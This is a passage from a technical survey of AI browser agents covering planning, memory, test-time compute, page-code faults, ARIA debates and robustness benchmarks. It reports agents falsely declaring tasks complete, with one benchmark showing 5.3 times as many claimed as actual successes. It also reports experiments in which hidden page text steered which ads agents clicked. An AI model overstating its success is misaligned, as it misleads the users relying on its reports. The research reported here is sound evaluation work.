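When a subgoal kept failing, the model received the history and decided whether to repair the plan or start over. A chart by Aghzal and colleagues shows that one such round raised both the share of subgoals reached and the share of tasks completed, though Gemini gained little. They call the improvement substantial but don't state its size in the text. The comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from a better plan and how much from a second attempt.

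The revised plans resembled the human ones less. For plans written in plain language, the share of human steps with an exact counterpart fell from 60.6 to 56.1 percent. For plans in PDDL, the share of missing steps rose from 2.2 to 14.5 percent. This may be partly because models were instructed to list only the remaining steps when saving a plan, so steps they had already finished would count as missing. There is also a good reason for a revised plan to differ, since the model has now seen the site. After finding the colour panel in the chair shop, for example, it can add "choose a colour", a step that neither it nor a person could have known about from the front page.

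### What the agent keeps between steps

To revise a plan sensibly, the model needs a record of what has happened, but a complete one soon becomes too long. *AMBER* states the aim of a shorter record as an approximation:

$$\pi(\cdot \mid x, o_t, C_t) \approx \pi(\cdot \mid x, H_t)$$

Here $x$ is the task, $o_t$ is the current page, $H_t$ is the full history, and $C_t$ is the shortened record of that history kept by the agent program. $C_t$ is good enough if the model would choose its next action with roughly the same probabilities as it would given $H_t$. This is difficult to achieve because the program has to select what to keep before it is clear what later steps will need.

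An agent program can drop old pages, as WebFovea does, or summarise them. *ColorBrowserAgent* (2026) keeps full detail for the current subgoal and reduces each finished one to a summary, so the record stays about the same size however long the task runs. The program in the *NorthCUA Technical Report* never summarises the request, the latest page or the last few steps. It prompts a model to summarise everything older by keeping the software's state and observed effects, condensing routine navigation, and leaving out old element locators, which could mislead the model later.

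In the chair shop, such a summary might read: "Price limit set to 200. List sorted by rating. Bergen chair first, €189, 4.8 stars. Colour not chosen." It rightly omits the reference number of the "Add to basket" button, but it also omits the second chair in the list, which the agent will need if the Bergen is sold out in grey. If the summary had wrongly said that the chair was in the basket, the model might never have checked.

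*REMORY* (2026) offers indirect evidence that summaries lose useful detail. It trains a small network to turn the history into numerical tokens that accompany the written summary. This improved two models' scores on long tasks, including BrowseComp, a web research benchmark. If the summaries had contained everything the models needed, the extra memory should not have helped.

### A history full of other tasks

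In *Evaluating Long-Context Reasoning in LLM-Based WebAgents*, Chung, Zhang and colleagues (2025) measured how much a long record can hurt an agent's performance. They took 56 tasks that Claude-based agents had already completed on live websites and split each into two parts, with the second depending on the first. For example, the first part might be to find hotels near an airport, and the second to find restaurants near "that airport". They inserted records of unrelated tasks between the two parts until the history reached a set length, from 25,000 to 150,000 tokens. For each step, the agent's memory held a thought, an action, a comment on the result and the page's address. They left the browser on the last page of the last unrelated task.

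Without the unrelated records, o4-mini completed 46.2 percent of the tasks and GPT-4.1 completed 44.4 percent. With a 150,000-token history, o4-mini completed 21.2 percent and GPT-4.1 completed 2.7 percent. Across all history lengths, GPT-4.1 ended 44 percent of its runs in a loop and o4-mini ended 43 percent that way, repeating failed actions until they ran out of steps. Claude 3.7 looped less often but stopped early more often, ending 16 percent of its runs before the task was complete.

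Many agents lost track of the goal. When the task was to find a park map for Six Flags in Mexico and the last unrelated record was about restaurants on Yelp, an agent would often keep looking for restaurants. GPT-4.1 failed to return to the right website in 72 percent of runs. Llama 4 returned to the right site but still failed the task in 43 percent of runs, more often than it succeeded. One agent remembered that it had been looking for cruises on Carnival's site but forgot the route, ran a general search and declared the task finished.

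As a simple remedy, Chung and colleagues had the model summarise the history relevant to the current task before each action. At 150,000 tokens this helped Claude 3.7, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini somewhat, though success rates stayed low. Telling the model to recognise loops and break out of them usually failed, much as WebFovea's notes about unchanged pages did.

The test is harsher than one long task because most of the history is irrelevant and the agent starts the second part on the wrong website. Some of the drop in performance therefore comes from the starting point rather than the length of the history. All four models also date from the first half of 2025. In tests by Enomoto and colleagues, including nine earlier pages from the same task improved results. A long history seems to do most harm when it contains other goals that the model can mistake for the current one.

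### More steps or longer thought

An agent with spare computing time can think longer before each action or take more actions. In *Thinking vs. Doing*, Shen, Bai and colleagues (2025) argue for more actions, because an action can reveal new information, such as whether a product is in stock, while extra thinking only uses what the model already has.

They first tested a 12-billion-parameter model, Gemma 3, on 62 WebArena tasks. Some reasoning clearly helped: the model completed 23.8 percent of tasks when it reasoned before acting and 14.8 percent when it didn't. From that starting point, they compared three ways to spend more computation:

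- Checking again. Whenever the model declared the task finished, the program asked it to reconsider, and it could go on acting. It changed its mind about a quarter of the time, and success rose to at least 28 percent.
- Thinking longer. The program told the model to wait and think again before each action. It changed its action only 15 percent of the time, and success levelled off at about 26 percent.
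- Voting. The model proposed three, five or seven actions at each step, and the program took the most common one. This cost the most and helped the least.

Checking again helped the model solve about three more of the 62 tasks, but with too much checking it began to replace correct answers with wrong ones.

Shen and colleagues then trained the model to make better use of extra steps. WebVoyager, one of the two benchmarks they used, consists of tasks on live websites. The success rates are in percent:

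| Step limit during training | WebVoyager | WebArena |
|---|---|---|
| No additional training | 55.8 | 18.3 |
| 10 throughout | 59.1 | 23.8 |
| 30 throughout | 45.2 | 19.0 |
| Rising from 10 to 30 | 64.8 | 26.1 |

A model allowed 30 steps per task from the start of training drifted into aimless exploration. A model whose step limit rose during training first learned direct routes, then learned to go back and try another when one failed. Its reasoning at each step became shorter as its runs grew longer. It still made recurring errors, such as returning to the Bing search page whenever something failed. In one run, it noted that a code repository dated from 2021 when the task required one from 2022, but submitted it anyway, an error that more steps would not have fixed.

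A later paper, *Agentic Test-Time Scaling for WebAgents* (Lee, Erdogan and colleagues, 2026), supports part of the argument. It tested voting with a larger model, gpt-oss-120b. On WebArena-Lite, ten proposals per step raised the success rate from 38.8 to 43.2 percent, and twenty brought no further gain. On Online-Mind2Web, whose tasks are longer, twenty proposals lowered the success rate from 22.6 to 15.1 percent while using about twenty times as many tokens. Lee and colleagues suspect that different wordings split the votes for the same action.

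But extra thought did help when it went into comparing the proposals. With five proposals per step, a further call to the model that chose among them raised the Online-Mind2Web result from 20.2 percent to 27.4 percent. This extra call sometimes overruled a choice on which the proposals had nearly all agreed, and which was right. Lee and colleagues therefore make it only when the proposals disagree. They measure disagreement by entropy,

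$$H = -\sum_a p(a)\log p(a)$$

where $p(a)$ is the share of proposals for action $a$. If all ten proposals are to type 200 into the price field, $H$ is 0 and the agent simply does it. If five are to sort, four to buy the Bergen chair at once and one to scroll, $H$ is about 0.94, and a second look is worth its cost. This beat voting by up to 11.8 percent and used fewer tokens than treating every step alike.

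On hard programming tasks, Li and Shi (2026), in *Interaction Scaling*, found the same pattern as Shen and colleagues. Longer reasoning and more samples stopped helping, while running the program, observing the result and revising it continued to help. However, running a program gives clearer feedback than most web pages do. In *Attributing Agentic Failure in Reasoning Vision-Language Models with Interactive 2D Environments* (2026), extended thinking raised the number of mazes solved only from 27 to 30 out of 45. Claude reasoned for a median of 579 tokens after a move that made progress but only 234 after one that changed nothing, which is when an agent most needs to reconsider.

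Other results contradict the broad claim that longer reasoning adds little. In the experiments by Enomoto and colleagues, a larger thinking budget helped GPT-5.1 considerably when it read HTML. *AgentWebBench* (2026) compared versions of two Qwen3 models with and without a thinking mode on web search and question answering, and the thinking versions did better and sent fewer malformed requests. Shen and colleagues lengthened a small model's reasoning by asking it to wait, which is a weak substitute for training a model to reason at length. Their result better supports the narrower claim that an agent has to act to find information that isn't on the page.

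*Timely Machine* (2026) measures an agent's budget in elapsed time instead of tokens. It argues that an agent should act often when its environment responds quickly and choose each action more carefully when it responds slowly. If the chair shop takes ten seconds to load each page, an agent that avoids a wrong click by thinking for a few seconds saves time.

### How small errors add up

Suppose that each step succeeds with probability 0.95, that errors are independent, and that a single error ruins the task. A task of 20 steps then succeeds with probability $0.95^{20} \approx 0.36$. Now let the agent notice and repair a share $r$ of its errors. If $\varepsilon$ is the chance of an error at each step and $n$ is the number of steps, the task succeeds with probability

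$$P = \bigl(1 - \varepsilon(1 - r)\bigr)^n$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.05$ and $r = 0.8$, only one step in a hundred ends in an unrepaired error, and $P = 0.99^{20} \approx 0.82$. Repairing four errors in five is thus worth as much as raising the reliability of each step from 95 to 99 percent. The effect grows with the length of the task:

| | 10 steps | 20 steps | 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| No errors repaired | 60% | 36% | 8% |
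| Four in five repaired | 90% | 82% | 61% |

The formula omits the extra steps that repairs take, which count against the step limit. Its assumptions are also too simple and can be wrong in either direction. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of agents on long tasks, calls independent errors a useful starting model but not an established law. According to the survey, runs tend either to go well or to derail badly, and researchers cannot yet reliably predict which.

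One reason is that errors stay in the history. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) describes how later steps reuse an early mistake, such as a missing filter, as if it were correct, so the result can be consistent and still wrong. If the agent wrongly treats the price limit as set, it will sort and compare the wrong chairs without a single failed action. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) finds that models make more errors when their own earlier errors are in the history, and estimates from a manual review that about a third of failures on WebShop, a simulated shop, fit this pattern. If such a history halved the chance of repair in the example above, from four in five to two in five, the success rate over 20 steps would fall from 82 to 54 percent.

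Differences between tasks, by contrast, raise the completion rate for a given average success rate per step. Suppose half of an agent's tasks are easy, with 99 percent success per step, and half are hard, with 91 percent. The average is still 95 percent, but over 20 steps the agent completes 82 percent of the easy tasks and 15 percent of the hard ones. That is 48 percent overall, compared with 36 percent if every step had a 95 percent chance of success. Steps within one task also differ. Lee and colleagues found that disagreement among proposals peaks at a few pivotal decisions, and more sharply in runs that fail, so an agent's average reliability over many routine clicks poorly predicts whether it will finish.

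Many errors also do no lasting damage, and a useless click usually wastes only one step. In the tests by Aghzal and colleagues, GPT-5-nano took about seven actions per task when given human plans, and about a third of its actions changed nothing. If each of these useless actions had made the task fail, it would have completed roughly 5 percent of the tasks instead of 36 percent. Other errors can't be repaired on the page. If the agent orders the Oslo chair by mistake, noticing it one step later helps only if the shop allows cancellations.

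## Page code that hides or mislabels controls

Some errors come from the page itself. The "Add to basket" buttons in the chair shop are real HTML buttons, so each has a role and a name in the accessibility tree. Many sites have controls that look just as good on the screen but lack a role or a name, or that sit where an agent program doesn't search.

### Missing roles and missing names

Suppose the shop makes its basket button from a `div`, a general-purpose container:

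```html
<div class="btn" onclick="addToBasket('turin')">Add to basket</div>
```

When a shop builds its "Add to basket" button from a `div`, the accessibility tree contains the words but doesn't mark them as a control. If an agent program numbers only buttons, links and form fields, the model has no way to refer to this one. Playwright numbers other nodes too, so the model can at least try clicking the text. An agent that reads screenshots sees an ordinary button, because the page's styles draw one. The driver can click the `div` by selector or coordinate, and the shop's script runs as usual. Agent programs can also look for indirect signs that an element is clickable. *Build agent-friendly websites*, Google's advice to web developers by Kulikowski and More, describes the style `cursor: pointer`, which turns the mouse pointer into a hand, as a strong signal.

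An icon without a label has the opposite fault, a role but no name:

```html
<button><svg class="icon-heart">...</svg></button>
<button><svg class="icon-basket">...</svg></button>
```

The accessibility tree lists two buttons without names. The driver can click either, but a model that reads only the tree cannot reliably distinguish the button that buys the chair from the one that saves it to a wish list. A screenshot shows the heart and basket icons, and the class names in the HTML would also identify the buttons.

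### Wrong names, and the Merj test

The usual remedy for a nameless icon is an ARIA attribute. ARIA (Accessible Rich Internet Applications) is a set of HTML attributes that set an element's role, name or state in the accessibility tree without changing how it looks. Because the attributes are invisible, a developer can easily overlook a wrong one:

```html
<button aria-label="Cancel">Save</button>
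<button aria-label="Save">Cancel</button>
```

An `aria-label` replaces a button's own text in the accessibility tree. If the "Save" and "Cancel" buttons have each other's names as their `aria-label`s, an agent that reads the tree and wants to save a document would choose the button that reads "Cancel" on the screen. An agent that reads screenshots would choose the correct button. The driver reports a successful click in either case.

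*How AI Agents Use Websites, Where They Fail, and What to Fix* (Zecchini, 2026) describes tests by Merj, a company that sells web engineering services. Merj ran several models repeatedly through 100 purpose-built tests and then on live pages. It recorded each action, whether the intended change took place, and where the sequence broke. In one test, Merj gave two buttons misleading ARIA labels and asked the agent to save a document. One agent clicked Cancel first in all 25 runs.

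That is very unlikely to be chance. An agent that made the mistake 80 percent of the time would have only about a 1 in 265 chance of making it 25 times in a row. But Merj planted the fault, so the test shows that a label can mislead an agent but doesn't measure how often real labels do. Zecchini also warns that the results apply to particular versions, since agents changed substantially after the work began in November 2025.

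Zecchini concludes that a large share of commercially important agent failures comes from faults that accessibility work already addresses. The planted tests can't establish how large that share is, because Merj chose which faults to include. Zecchini also concludes that companies need to measure agents on their own sites. This favours Merj's business, but the reasoning is sound. Companies may hear about a broken button when a person complains, but an agent that retries a form eleven times looks like one persistent visitor in the site's statistics.

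### An experiment with advertisements

In *Machine-Readable Ads*, Nitu, Mühle and Stöckl (2025) changed the code of the same advertisement several times and counted how often agents clicked it. They copied the site of an Austrian newspaper, the *Tiroler Tageszeitung*, and gave agents tasks such as taking out a digital subscription. GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash ran in Browser Use, which reads the DOM and acts through Playwright. OpenAI's Operator worked from screenshots. Each model ran ten times on each version of the page.

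Banners at the sides of the page and a "Subscribe" button in the header all led to the subscription offer. When a banner was only a linked picture, no agent clicked it, even if the picture had an "Order Now" button drawn into it. When a real HTML button was laid over the picture, Claude and GPT-4o each clicked it in 7 of 10 runs and Gemini in 5. Operator used the header button every time.

The header makes these zeros hard to interpret, because an agent that can see a banner may still prefer a plain "Subscribe" button. The researchers think Operator could in theory recognise a painted banner. In at least one version of the banners, the links also had the wrong ARIA role, `banner`, which means the header area of a page, not an advertisement. That role replaces the link's own, so the accessibility tree would not have listed a link there.

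The researchers then tried describing the banners in text that a sighted visitor wouldn't see. These are the runs out of ten in which each model clicked a banner:

| Addition to the banner | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.0 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text, positioned off the screen | 9 | 10 | 10 |
| `aria-label` or `aria-description` | 0 | 4 | 10 |
| Hidden text with the role `presentation` | 0 | 2 | 10 |
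| Screen-reader text with `aria-hidden` | 0 | 3 | 10 |
| A made-up attribute, `data-llm-description` | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Ordinary text worked for all three models, while the effect of ARIA attributes ranged from nothing to ten clicks out of ten. The page and the agent program were the same, so that difference comes from the models. The `aria-hidden` attribute removes text from the accessibility tree, so Browser Use must have passed the text on from the DOM for Gemini to get the clicks in that row. A site owner who checks only the accessibility tree can therefore be wrong about what an agent receives.

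### Canvas, shadow DOM and frames

Suppose the shop draws its fabric samples on a canvas:

```html
<canvas id="fabrics" width="600" height="80"></canvas>
<script>drawSamples(document.getElementById('fabrics'))</script>
```

Suppose a shop draws a strip of six coloured squares on a canvas. Like anything drawn on a canvas, the squares appear only in a screenshot, which doesn't show which of them respond to a click. Clicking the canvas by element reference hits the middle of the strip, so the model has to give coordinates to choose the grey square. The shop could put ordinary buttons between the canvas tags for screen readers, but the browser doesn't draw them, so they can't be clicked with a mouse.

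The browser's own permission prompts are harder for agents to handle because they aren't part of the page. When the newspaper site asked for the visitor's location, the agents in the experiment by Nitu and colleagues couldn't operate the prompt. Browser Use avoided the prompt by approving such requests in advance, and Operator by rejecting them automatically.

Shadow DOM causes trouble of a different sort. It lets a component, such as a colour picker, keep its elements in a separate tree, where the rest of the page's styles and selectors don't interfere with them. Developer tools display it roughly like this:

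```html
<colour-picker>
  #shadow-root (open)
    <button>Grey</button>
    <button>Blue</button>
</colour-picker>
```

The browser draws these buttons normally and merges them into its accessibility tree, so agents that use either the tree or a screenshot can perceive them. An agent that reads HTML may receive only an empty `<colour-picker>` tag, because the usual way of writing out a page's HTML skips shadow trees. Playwright's CSS selectors and locators search open shadow trees automatically, but its XPath selectors don't. In Selenium, the program has to request the component's shadow root and search inside it.

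A component can also declare its shadow tree closed, which stops scripts on the page from accessing the elements inside it. An agent program that collects elements with such a script misses any buttons in the tree, even though they are visible and a click at their coordinates would work.

Frames split a page more completely. A shop may leave card payments to another company, whose form appears in an embedded page:

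```html
<iframe src="https://pay.example/card"></iframe>
```

A screenshot shows the card fields as if they belonged to the shop. The shop's HTML contains only the line above, and the fields appear in the tree only if the agent program collects every frame's tree and joins them, as Playwright does. The driver can type into the fields once it is working in the right frame. In Selenium that takes an extra command:

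```python
driver.switch_to.frame(0)
```

If the agent program doesn't look inside the frame that holds the card number field, its search for the field ends in "element not found", and the model may conclude that the shop doesn't accept cards. The fault would be in the agent program, and the model is unlikely to discover it by reasoning about the error message. After clicks, WebFovea likewise checked only the main page for changes and missed those inside a frame.

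### Menus that need hovering, lists that need scrolling

Some content is missing only until the visitor does something. The shop's navigation might hide its categories until the mouse is over the word "Chairs":

```html
<li class="menu">Chairs
  <ul><li><a href="/chairs/office">Office chairs</a></li></ul>
</li>
<style>
  .menu ul { display: none }
  .menu:hover ul { display: block }
</style>
```

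Both the tree and the screenshot contain the word "Chairs" but no categories, though the screenshot may include a small arrow as a hint. The HTML contains the link and its address. A direct click on the hidden link fails in both drivers because the link takes up no space on the page. Both drivers can move the mouse over "Chairs" first, but the model can do this only if the agent program offers a hover action. Kulikowski and More describe pages with complex hover states as "functionally broken for agents". That is too strong, since WebFovea read values from charts by hovering after Han added that action.

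A list that loads as the visitor scrolls may depend on a single line of script:

```js
new IntersectionObserver(loadMoreChairs).observe(endOfList)
```

The browser runs `loadMoreChairs` when the end of the list comes into view. Until then, the twenty-first chair is absent from the tree, the HTML and the screenshot. Some sites also remove entries that the visitor has scrolled past, so no single snapshot contains the whole list. If the shop's sorting script rearranges only the chairs already loaded, the agent would buy the best of the first twenty.

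The driver can scroll a page easily, but the model has to decide to scroll. Nitu and colleagues put a discount code on the tenth page of an endlessly loading feed and asked models to find it by the advertiser's name. None of the 30 runs found it. Claude scrolled 2.5 times on average, GPT-4o 0.8 times and Gemini 0.7 times, and no run scrolled more than five times. Most runs gave up or tried other addresses on the site. When the models were asked to browse for discount codes, Claude found an offer one screen down in 8 of 10 runs, Gemini found it once and GPT-4o never did. The scroll action worked, so these failures happened because the models stopped using it. All three models are now old, and newer ones may keep scrolling for longer.

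Operator did better with a carousel, a panel that rotates through several slides. It pressed the arrows and found the discount code on the third slide in every run. Claude also found the code every time, but only because it took so long to choose an action that the third slide appeared by itself. Nearly every run, including all of Operator's, missed a code that appeared for two seconds in a video. When the researchers put the same offer in hidden text, the agents in Browser Use read the text and ignored the video.

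### How common the faults are

The accessibility organisation WebAIM scans the home pages of the million most popular websites every year. WebAIM's *Tolerating Inaccessibility* (2026) gives an average of 56.1 detected errors per page in 2026, up from 51 in 2025. Search Engine Journal's *The Accessibility Tree Is How AI Agents Read Your Site* (2026) lists WebAIM's figures by type:

| Fault | Share of home pages, 2026 |
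|---|---|
| Low-contrast text | 83.9% |
| Image without a text description | 53.1% |
| Form field without a label | 51% |
| Link without a name | 46.3% |
| Button without a name | 30.6% |

The average error count overstates the problem for agents that read the tree because it includes low contrast, which doesn't affect them. Low contrast accounted for 29.6 of the 51 errors per page in the previous edition (WebAIM, 2025). The scan also understates the problem in one respect, because software can detect that a button has no name but can't reliably judge whether a name is right. The swapped "Save" and "Cancel" labels would probably pass.

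For *State of Ecommerce Accessibility 2026*, Davies (2026) scanned 59,400 product pages, which are closer to a purchase than home pages are. The pages came from shops built on Shopify and WooCommerce, and 64 percent had at least one fault that the scanning tool rated critical. Neither survey ran any agents, so neither measured how often agents fail because of these faults. A single nameless button at the checkout can stop an order, but error counts also include faults that don't affect orders, such as a nameless link in the footer.

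### The advice to add ARIA, and the objection to it

OpenAI and Google both encourage site owners to fix such faults for the sake of agents. OpenAI's *Publishers and Developers FAQ* recommended adding ARIA roles, labels and states to buttons, menus and forms so that the agent in its Atlas browser could interpret them. OpenAI has since withdrawn that browser (*ChatGPT Atlas retirement*). In Google's guidance, Kulikowski and More recommend real `<button>` and `<a>` elements and a `<label>` tied to each form field, with ARIA roles only where a site can't use the proper element. Chrome's page-auditing tool, Lighthouse, now has a category for agents, and Chrome for Developers' *Lighthouse agentic browsing scoring* calls the accessibility tree their "primary data model". Not every agent relies mainly on that tree, as Operator's use of screenshots and Browser Use's handling of `aria-hidden` text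 show.

Adrian Roselli, an accessibility specialist, objected to OpenAI's version. In Roselli (2025), in *OpenAI, ARIA, and SEO*, the argument is that ARIA should only be a fallback for what HTML can't express, and that a general call to add it will make pages worse for disabled people. Take the clickable `div` again, after a developer has followed the advice halfway:

```html
<div role="button" onclick="addToBasket('turin')">Add to basket</div>
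```

A tree-reading agent now finds a button and can click it. Someone using the Tab key still skips it, because a role doesn't make an element reachable by keyboard. Adding `tabindex="0"`, as Google's advice does, fixes that, but pressing Enter still does nothing unless the shop writes more script. A `<button>` would have done all of this without ARIA.

Roselli also expects marketers to fill ARIA labels with keywords, as they have long done with image descriptions. If the shop labelled each basket button "Add to basket, best cheap office chair, free delivery", the label might attract an agent, but a blind customer would hear it at every chair on the page. Nitu and colleagues' results give advertisers some reason to try this, since hidden text raised the click rate on banners from zero to nearly 100%.

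WebAIM's statistics support the objection less firmly than its supporters suggest. In 2026, pages with ARIA averaged 59.1 errors and pages without it 42, according to Search Engine Journal, which sides with Roselli on this basis. But *Websites got less accessible in 2026 as AI sped up the build* (McSaveney, 2026) points out that WebAIM doesn't conclude that ARIA caused the extra errors, because pages that use it are also more complex. Since 2025, the average had risen by about 2 from 57 on pages with ARIA, and by 15 from 27 on pages without it. This fits poorly with Roselli's later comment that ARIA abuse is part of the reason the web is getting worse. A narrower finding from WebAIM's 2025 edition is better evidence for the objection. That year, 35 percent of ARIA menus introduced barriers because they lacked the markup or behaviour that such a menu needs.

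The two sides disagree more about how site owners will respond than about the remedy. Real buttons, labelled fields and visible text help both screen-reader users and agents that read the accessibility tree, and Roselli does not object to them. W3C's strategy staff took a similar position in an October 2026 discussion paper, which is not a standard. According to Accessibility.build's *W3C’s AI Era Paper* (2026), the staff put people's needs first wherever they conflict with an agent's, and ask the group responsible for ARIA to draft guidance against misuses such as placing prompts for agents in an `aria-label`.

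## Redesigned pages, interruptions and failed actions

A page with correct roles and names can still defeat an agent if it changes, or if it responds in an unexpected way. Four kinds of change affect scripts and agents differently:

| Change | Example in the chair shop | Script written in advance | Browser agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| New layout or code | The price field moves to the right and gets a new id | Stops if its selector no longer matches | Reads the new page and usually carries on |
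| New workflow | The field now sits behind a "Filters" button and takes effect only after "Apply" | Stops at the missing field | Has to discover both new steps |
| Interruption | An advertisement covers the list | Stops, unless the programmer planned for it | Can close the advertisement if it recognises it |
| Action that fails or changes meaning | The first click on "Add to basket" does nothing | Finishes without an error, unless the programmer added a check | Has to notice, and then try again or try something else |

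The outcome in the first row can also be reversed. If the shop restyles the whole page but keeps the element ids, the script still runs, while an agent that works from screenshots faces an unfamiliar page.

### Three sites in six designs

Ishmam and Marino built *TimeWarp* to measure the effect of redesigns. It has an encyclopedia, a news site and a shop, each in six versions modelled on different eras of the web. The two oldest versions have features such as a search box at the bottom of the page and long articles without a table of contents. Version 5 resembles a busy modern site, with icons for search buttons, suggestions that drop down during typing, and pop-up advertisements in the shop. Version 6 is plainer. All six versions have the same articles, products and 231 goals, which makes 1,386 tasks, and a program checks the answers. The models were trained on 128 of the goals and tested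 on the other 103, three times per version. People completed 97.1 percent of the test goals in every version.

These are the success rates, in percent, for Qwen3-VL 8B without additional training:

| Page representation | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accessibility tree | 20.7 | 22.0 | 24.6 | 27.5 | 19.4 | 23.9 |
| Marked screenshot | 2.6 | 4.5 | 7.8 | 21.4 | 14.2 | 21.0 |

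The gap between the best and worst versions was 8.1 points with the tree and 18.8 with marked screenshots. Some of the smaller gap may be chance, but the larger one is far too big to be chance. With the tree, the model did worst on the busy modern version, which has the most complicated code. With screenshots, it did worst on the oldest versions, which have simple code but layouts that are hard to navigate by eye.

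Ishmam and Marino conclude that text is more robust than images, probably because a redesign changes a page's appearance more than its code. Their results for Gemma 3 12B support this less clearly. Its gap was 6.5 points with the tree and 7.4 with marked screenshots, though the screenshot loss was proportionally larger because those scores started lower.

### Training on one design

Small models often need training on web tasks before they are useful, and that training can tie them to one design. Ishmam and Marino trained Qwen-3 4B to imitate successful runs on some of the versions, using the accessibility tree, and then tested it on all six. The success rates are again in percent:

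| Training data | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.0 | 18.4 | 19.4 | 20.7 | 18.8 | 23.0 |
| Version 1 only | 23.0 | 19.1 | 16.5 | 15.2 | 9.7 | 12.9 |
| Version 5 only | 13.6 | 18.8 | 15.5 | 16.8 | 20.1 | 17.8 |
| Versions 1 to 5 | 31.7 | 30.4 | 31.7 | 31.3 | 31.0 | 29.7 |

Training on the oldest design raised the model's score by one point on that design but lowered it by nine on the modern one. Training on five designs brought its score to 29.7 percent on version 6, which was not used in training. But the five designs also supplied about five times as many example runs, and in a separate test the same model kept improving as the number of examples grew, so the table doesn't distinguish the benefit of variety from that of more data. Training on a single design did help Llama-3.1 8B, which completed at most 1 percent of the tasks before this training and between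 7 and 18 percent after training on version 1 alone.

A recorded sequence of clicks is of little use once the site has changed, and *SkillShift-Bench* (2026) tests agents' learned procedures for the same weakness. *TimeWarp* collected training runs on six site designs by having people refine one written plan per goal on a single design, then having a teacher agent carry out that plan on all six. The teacher succeeded on 757 of 768 training tasks. It had the expected answers as well as the plans, so its success rate is weak evidence of how an unaided agent would perform. Still, the result suggests that the redesigns seldom made a task impossible for an agent that already knew what to do.

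The other models in the experiment had between 4 and 12 billion parameters, and the best of them reached 37.7 percent overall. Larger models may react less, or differently, to a redesign, but *TimeWarp* has no results for them.

### Seven conditions for each task

*StressWeb* (Bai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested larger models on a wider range of changes. An AI pipeline built ten websites, including a shop, a calendar and a file manager, and people checked and corrected them. The agents attempted 149 tasks on these sites, each under seven conditions. At every step they received the page's HTML, the current and two previous screenshots, and a list of all their past actions. They acted through Playwright and could take up to 100 steps.

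The score is the share of checkpoints passed, such as reaching the right page or filling in a form field correctly. A run that fails the task can still earn most of its checkpoints. These are averages over eight models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro:

| Condition | What changes | Checkpoints passed | Steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | Nothing | 53.9% | 62 |
| Disordered code | Text in fragments, hidden and decoy elements, altered attributes | 49.8% | 64 |
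| Disordered appearance | Elements resized, rotated or moved | 45.8% | 64 |
| Failed actions | Clicks and typing fail at random, with a probability of 35% | 46.1% | 67 |
| Pop-ups | Windows with varying messages and ways of closing them | 43.0% | 73 |
| Double click, with a notice | Some controls need a double click, and the page says so | 31.3% | 87 |
| Double click, no notice | The same, without the explanation | 26.2% | 91 |

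People, in this case computer science graduate students, passed every checkpoint in every condition.

Disordered code lowered each model's score by 2 to 6 points. Disordered appearance lowered scores more, by up to 13 points for Claude Opus 4.5. The models had both the HTML and the screenshots, so they could use one when the other was confusing. An agent that receives only one of them might lose many more points, as Qwen3-VL did with marked screenshots in *TimeWarp*.

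The human step counts make the failed-action condition easier to interpret. If an action fails with probability 0.35 and the user simply repeats it until it works, it takes an average of

$$\frac{1}{1 - 0.35} \approx 1.54$$

attempts. People needed 7.0 steps on the clean sites, so retrying alone should bring them to about 10.8, and they actually took 10.3. The agents' steps rose by only 7 percent, from 62 to 67. Either they left many failed actions unrepaired, or they were already wasting so many steps that the failures made little difference to the count. Some runs would also have reached the 100-step limit.

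### When one click is no longer enough

The models lost the most points in the last two conditions, where a single click on certain controls now only selected the item and a double click was needed to open or confirm it. Without a notice, they lost between 19 and 32 points. With the notice, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro regained 10 points, GLM-4.6V regained less than one, and the average gain was about 5.

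The agents mostly responded by repeating the same action. At least 96 percent of runs in these two conditions contained the same action twice in a row, compared with 58 percent on the clean sites, and one agent performed an identical action 92 times. An agent's repeated clicks don't register as a double click, because the agent calls the model between them and a browser requires the two clicks to come within a fraction of a second of each other. Many agents also failed to notice that they had made no progress. In the worst case, they claimed 5.3 times as many successes as they had achieved.

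Bai and colleagues attribute these results to models relying on learned habits instead of adapting to feedback. That explanation assumes that the agents could double-click. The prompt in the paper gives examples of clicking, typing and pressing keys, but omits the full list of actions. If the agent program had no double-click action, a model that understood the notice still couldn't have followed it. The 10 points that two of the models regained suggest that double-clicking was somehow possible, but confirming this would require the full list.

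This change also probably doesn't represent the web well. Online file managers do use one click to select a file and two to open it, so the rule is natural on one of the ten test sites. But a shop that required double clicks for ordinary buttons would confuse its customers and probably drop the rule quickly. The loss of about 28 points is therefore a poor estimate of the loss from a typical redesign. The condition does test whether an agent notices that a click had no effect and tries something different, which agents also need to do after much more common changes, such as when a price filter starts waiting for "Apply". Pop-ups and failed actions, which caused losses of 11 and 8 points, are closer to everyday browsing, though few working sites lose a third of all clicks.

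### Pop-up banners

For *BrowserArena*, Anupam, Brown and colleagues (2025) paid participants to submit 109 tasks for the live web, watch two agents attempt each one, and mark the steps that went wrong. All the agents ran in Browser Use, each with one of five models from the first half of 2025 or earlier. The researchers then tested three recurring problems separately: closing pop-up banners, getting past CAPTCHAs, and going straight to a web address instead of searching for it.

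For the first test, the agents had 80 tasks on the BBC's website, which reliably showed them a privacy banner. Another model, o4-mini, read the logs and recorded what had happened:

| | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Llama 4 Maverick | o4-mini | Gemini 2.5 Pro | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noticed the banner | 100% | 99% | 91% | 54% | 0% |
| Closed it after noticing it | 8% | 18% | 18% | 5% | – |
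| Declared the task complete | 3% | 4% | 24% | 8% | 54% |

DeepSeek-R1 can't process images and never mentioned the banner, yet it declared success most often. Anupam and colleagues take this as evidence that it misleads users, but the data don't establish that, because the last row records only what the agents stated and the test did not check their answers. The tasks asked for things like the day's headlines, which stay in the DOM when a banner covers them on the screen, so DeepSeek-R1 may have read them there. In that case, the banner did the most harm to the agents that saw it, tried to close it and couldn't. The results also don't show whether those models picked the wrong control or Browser Use was unable to operate the right one.

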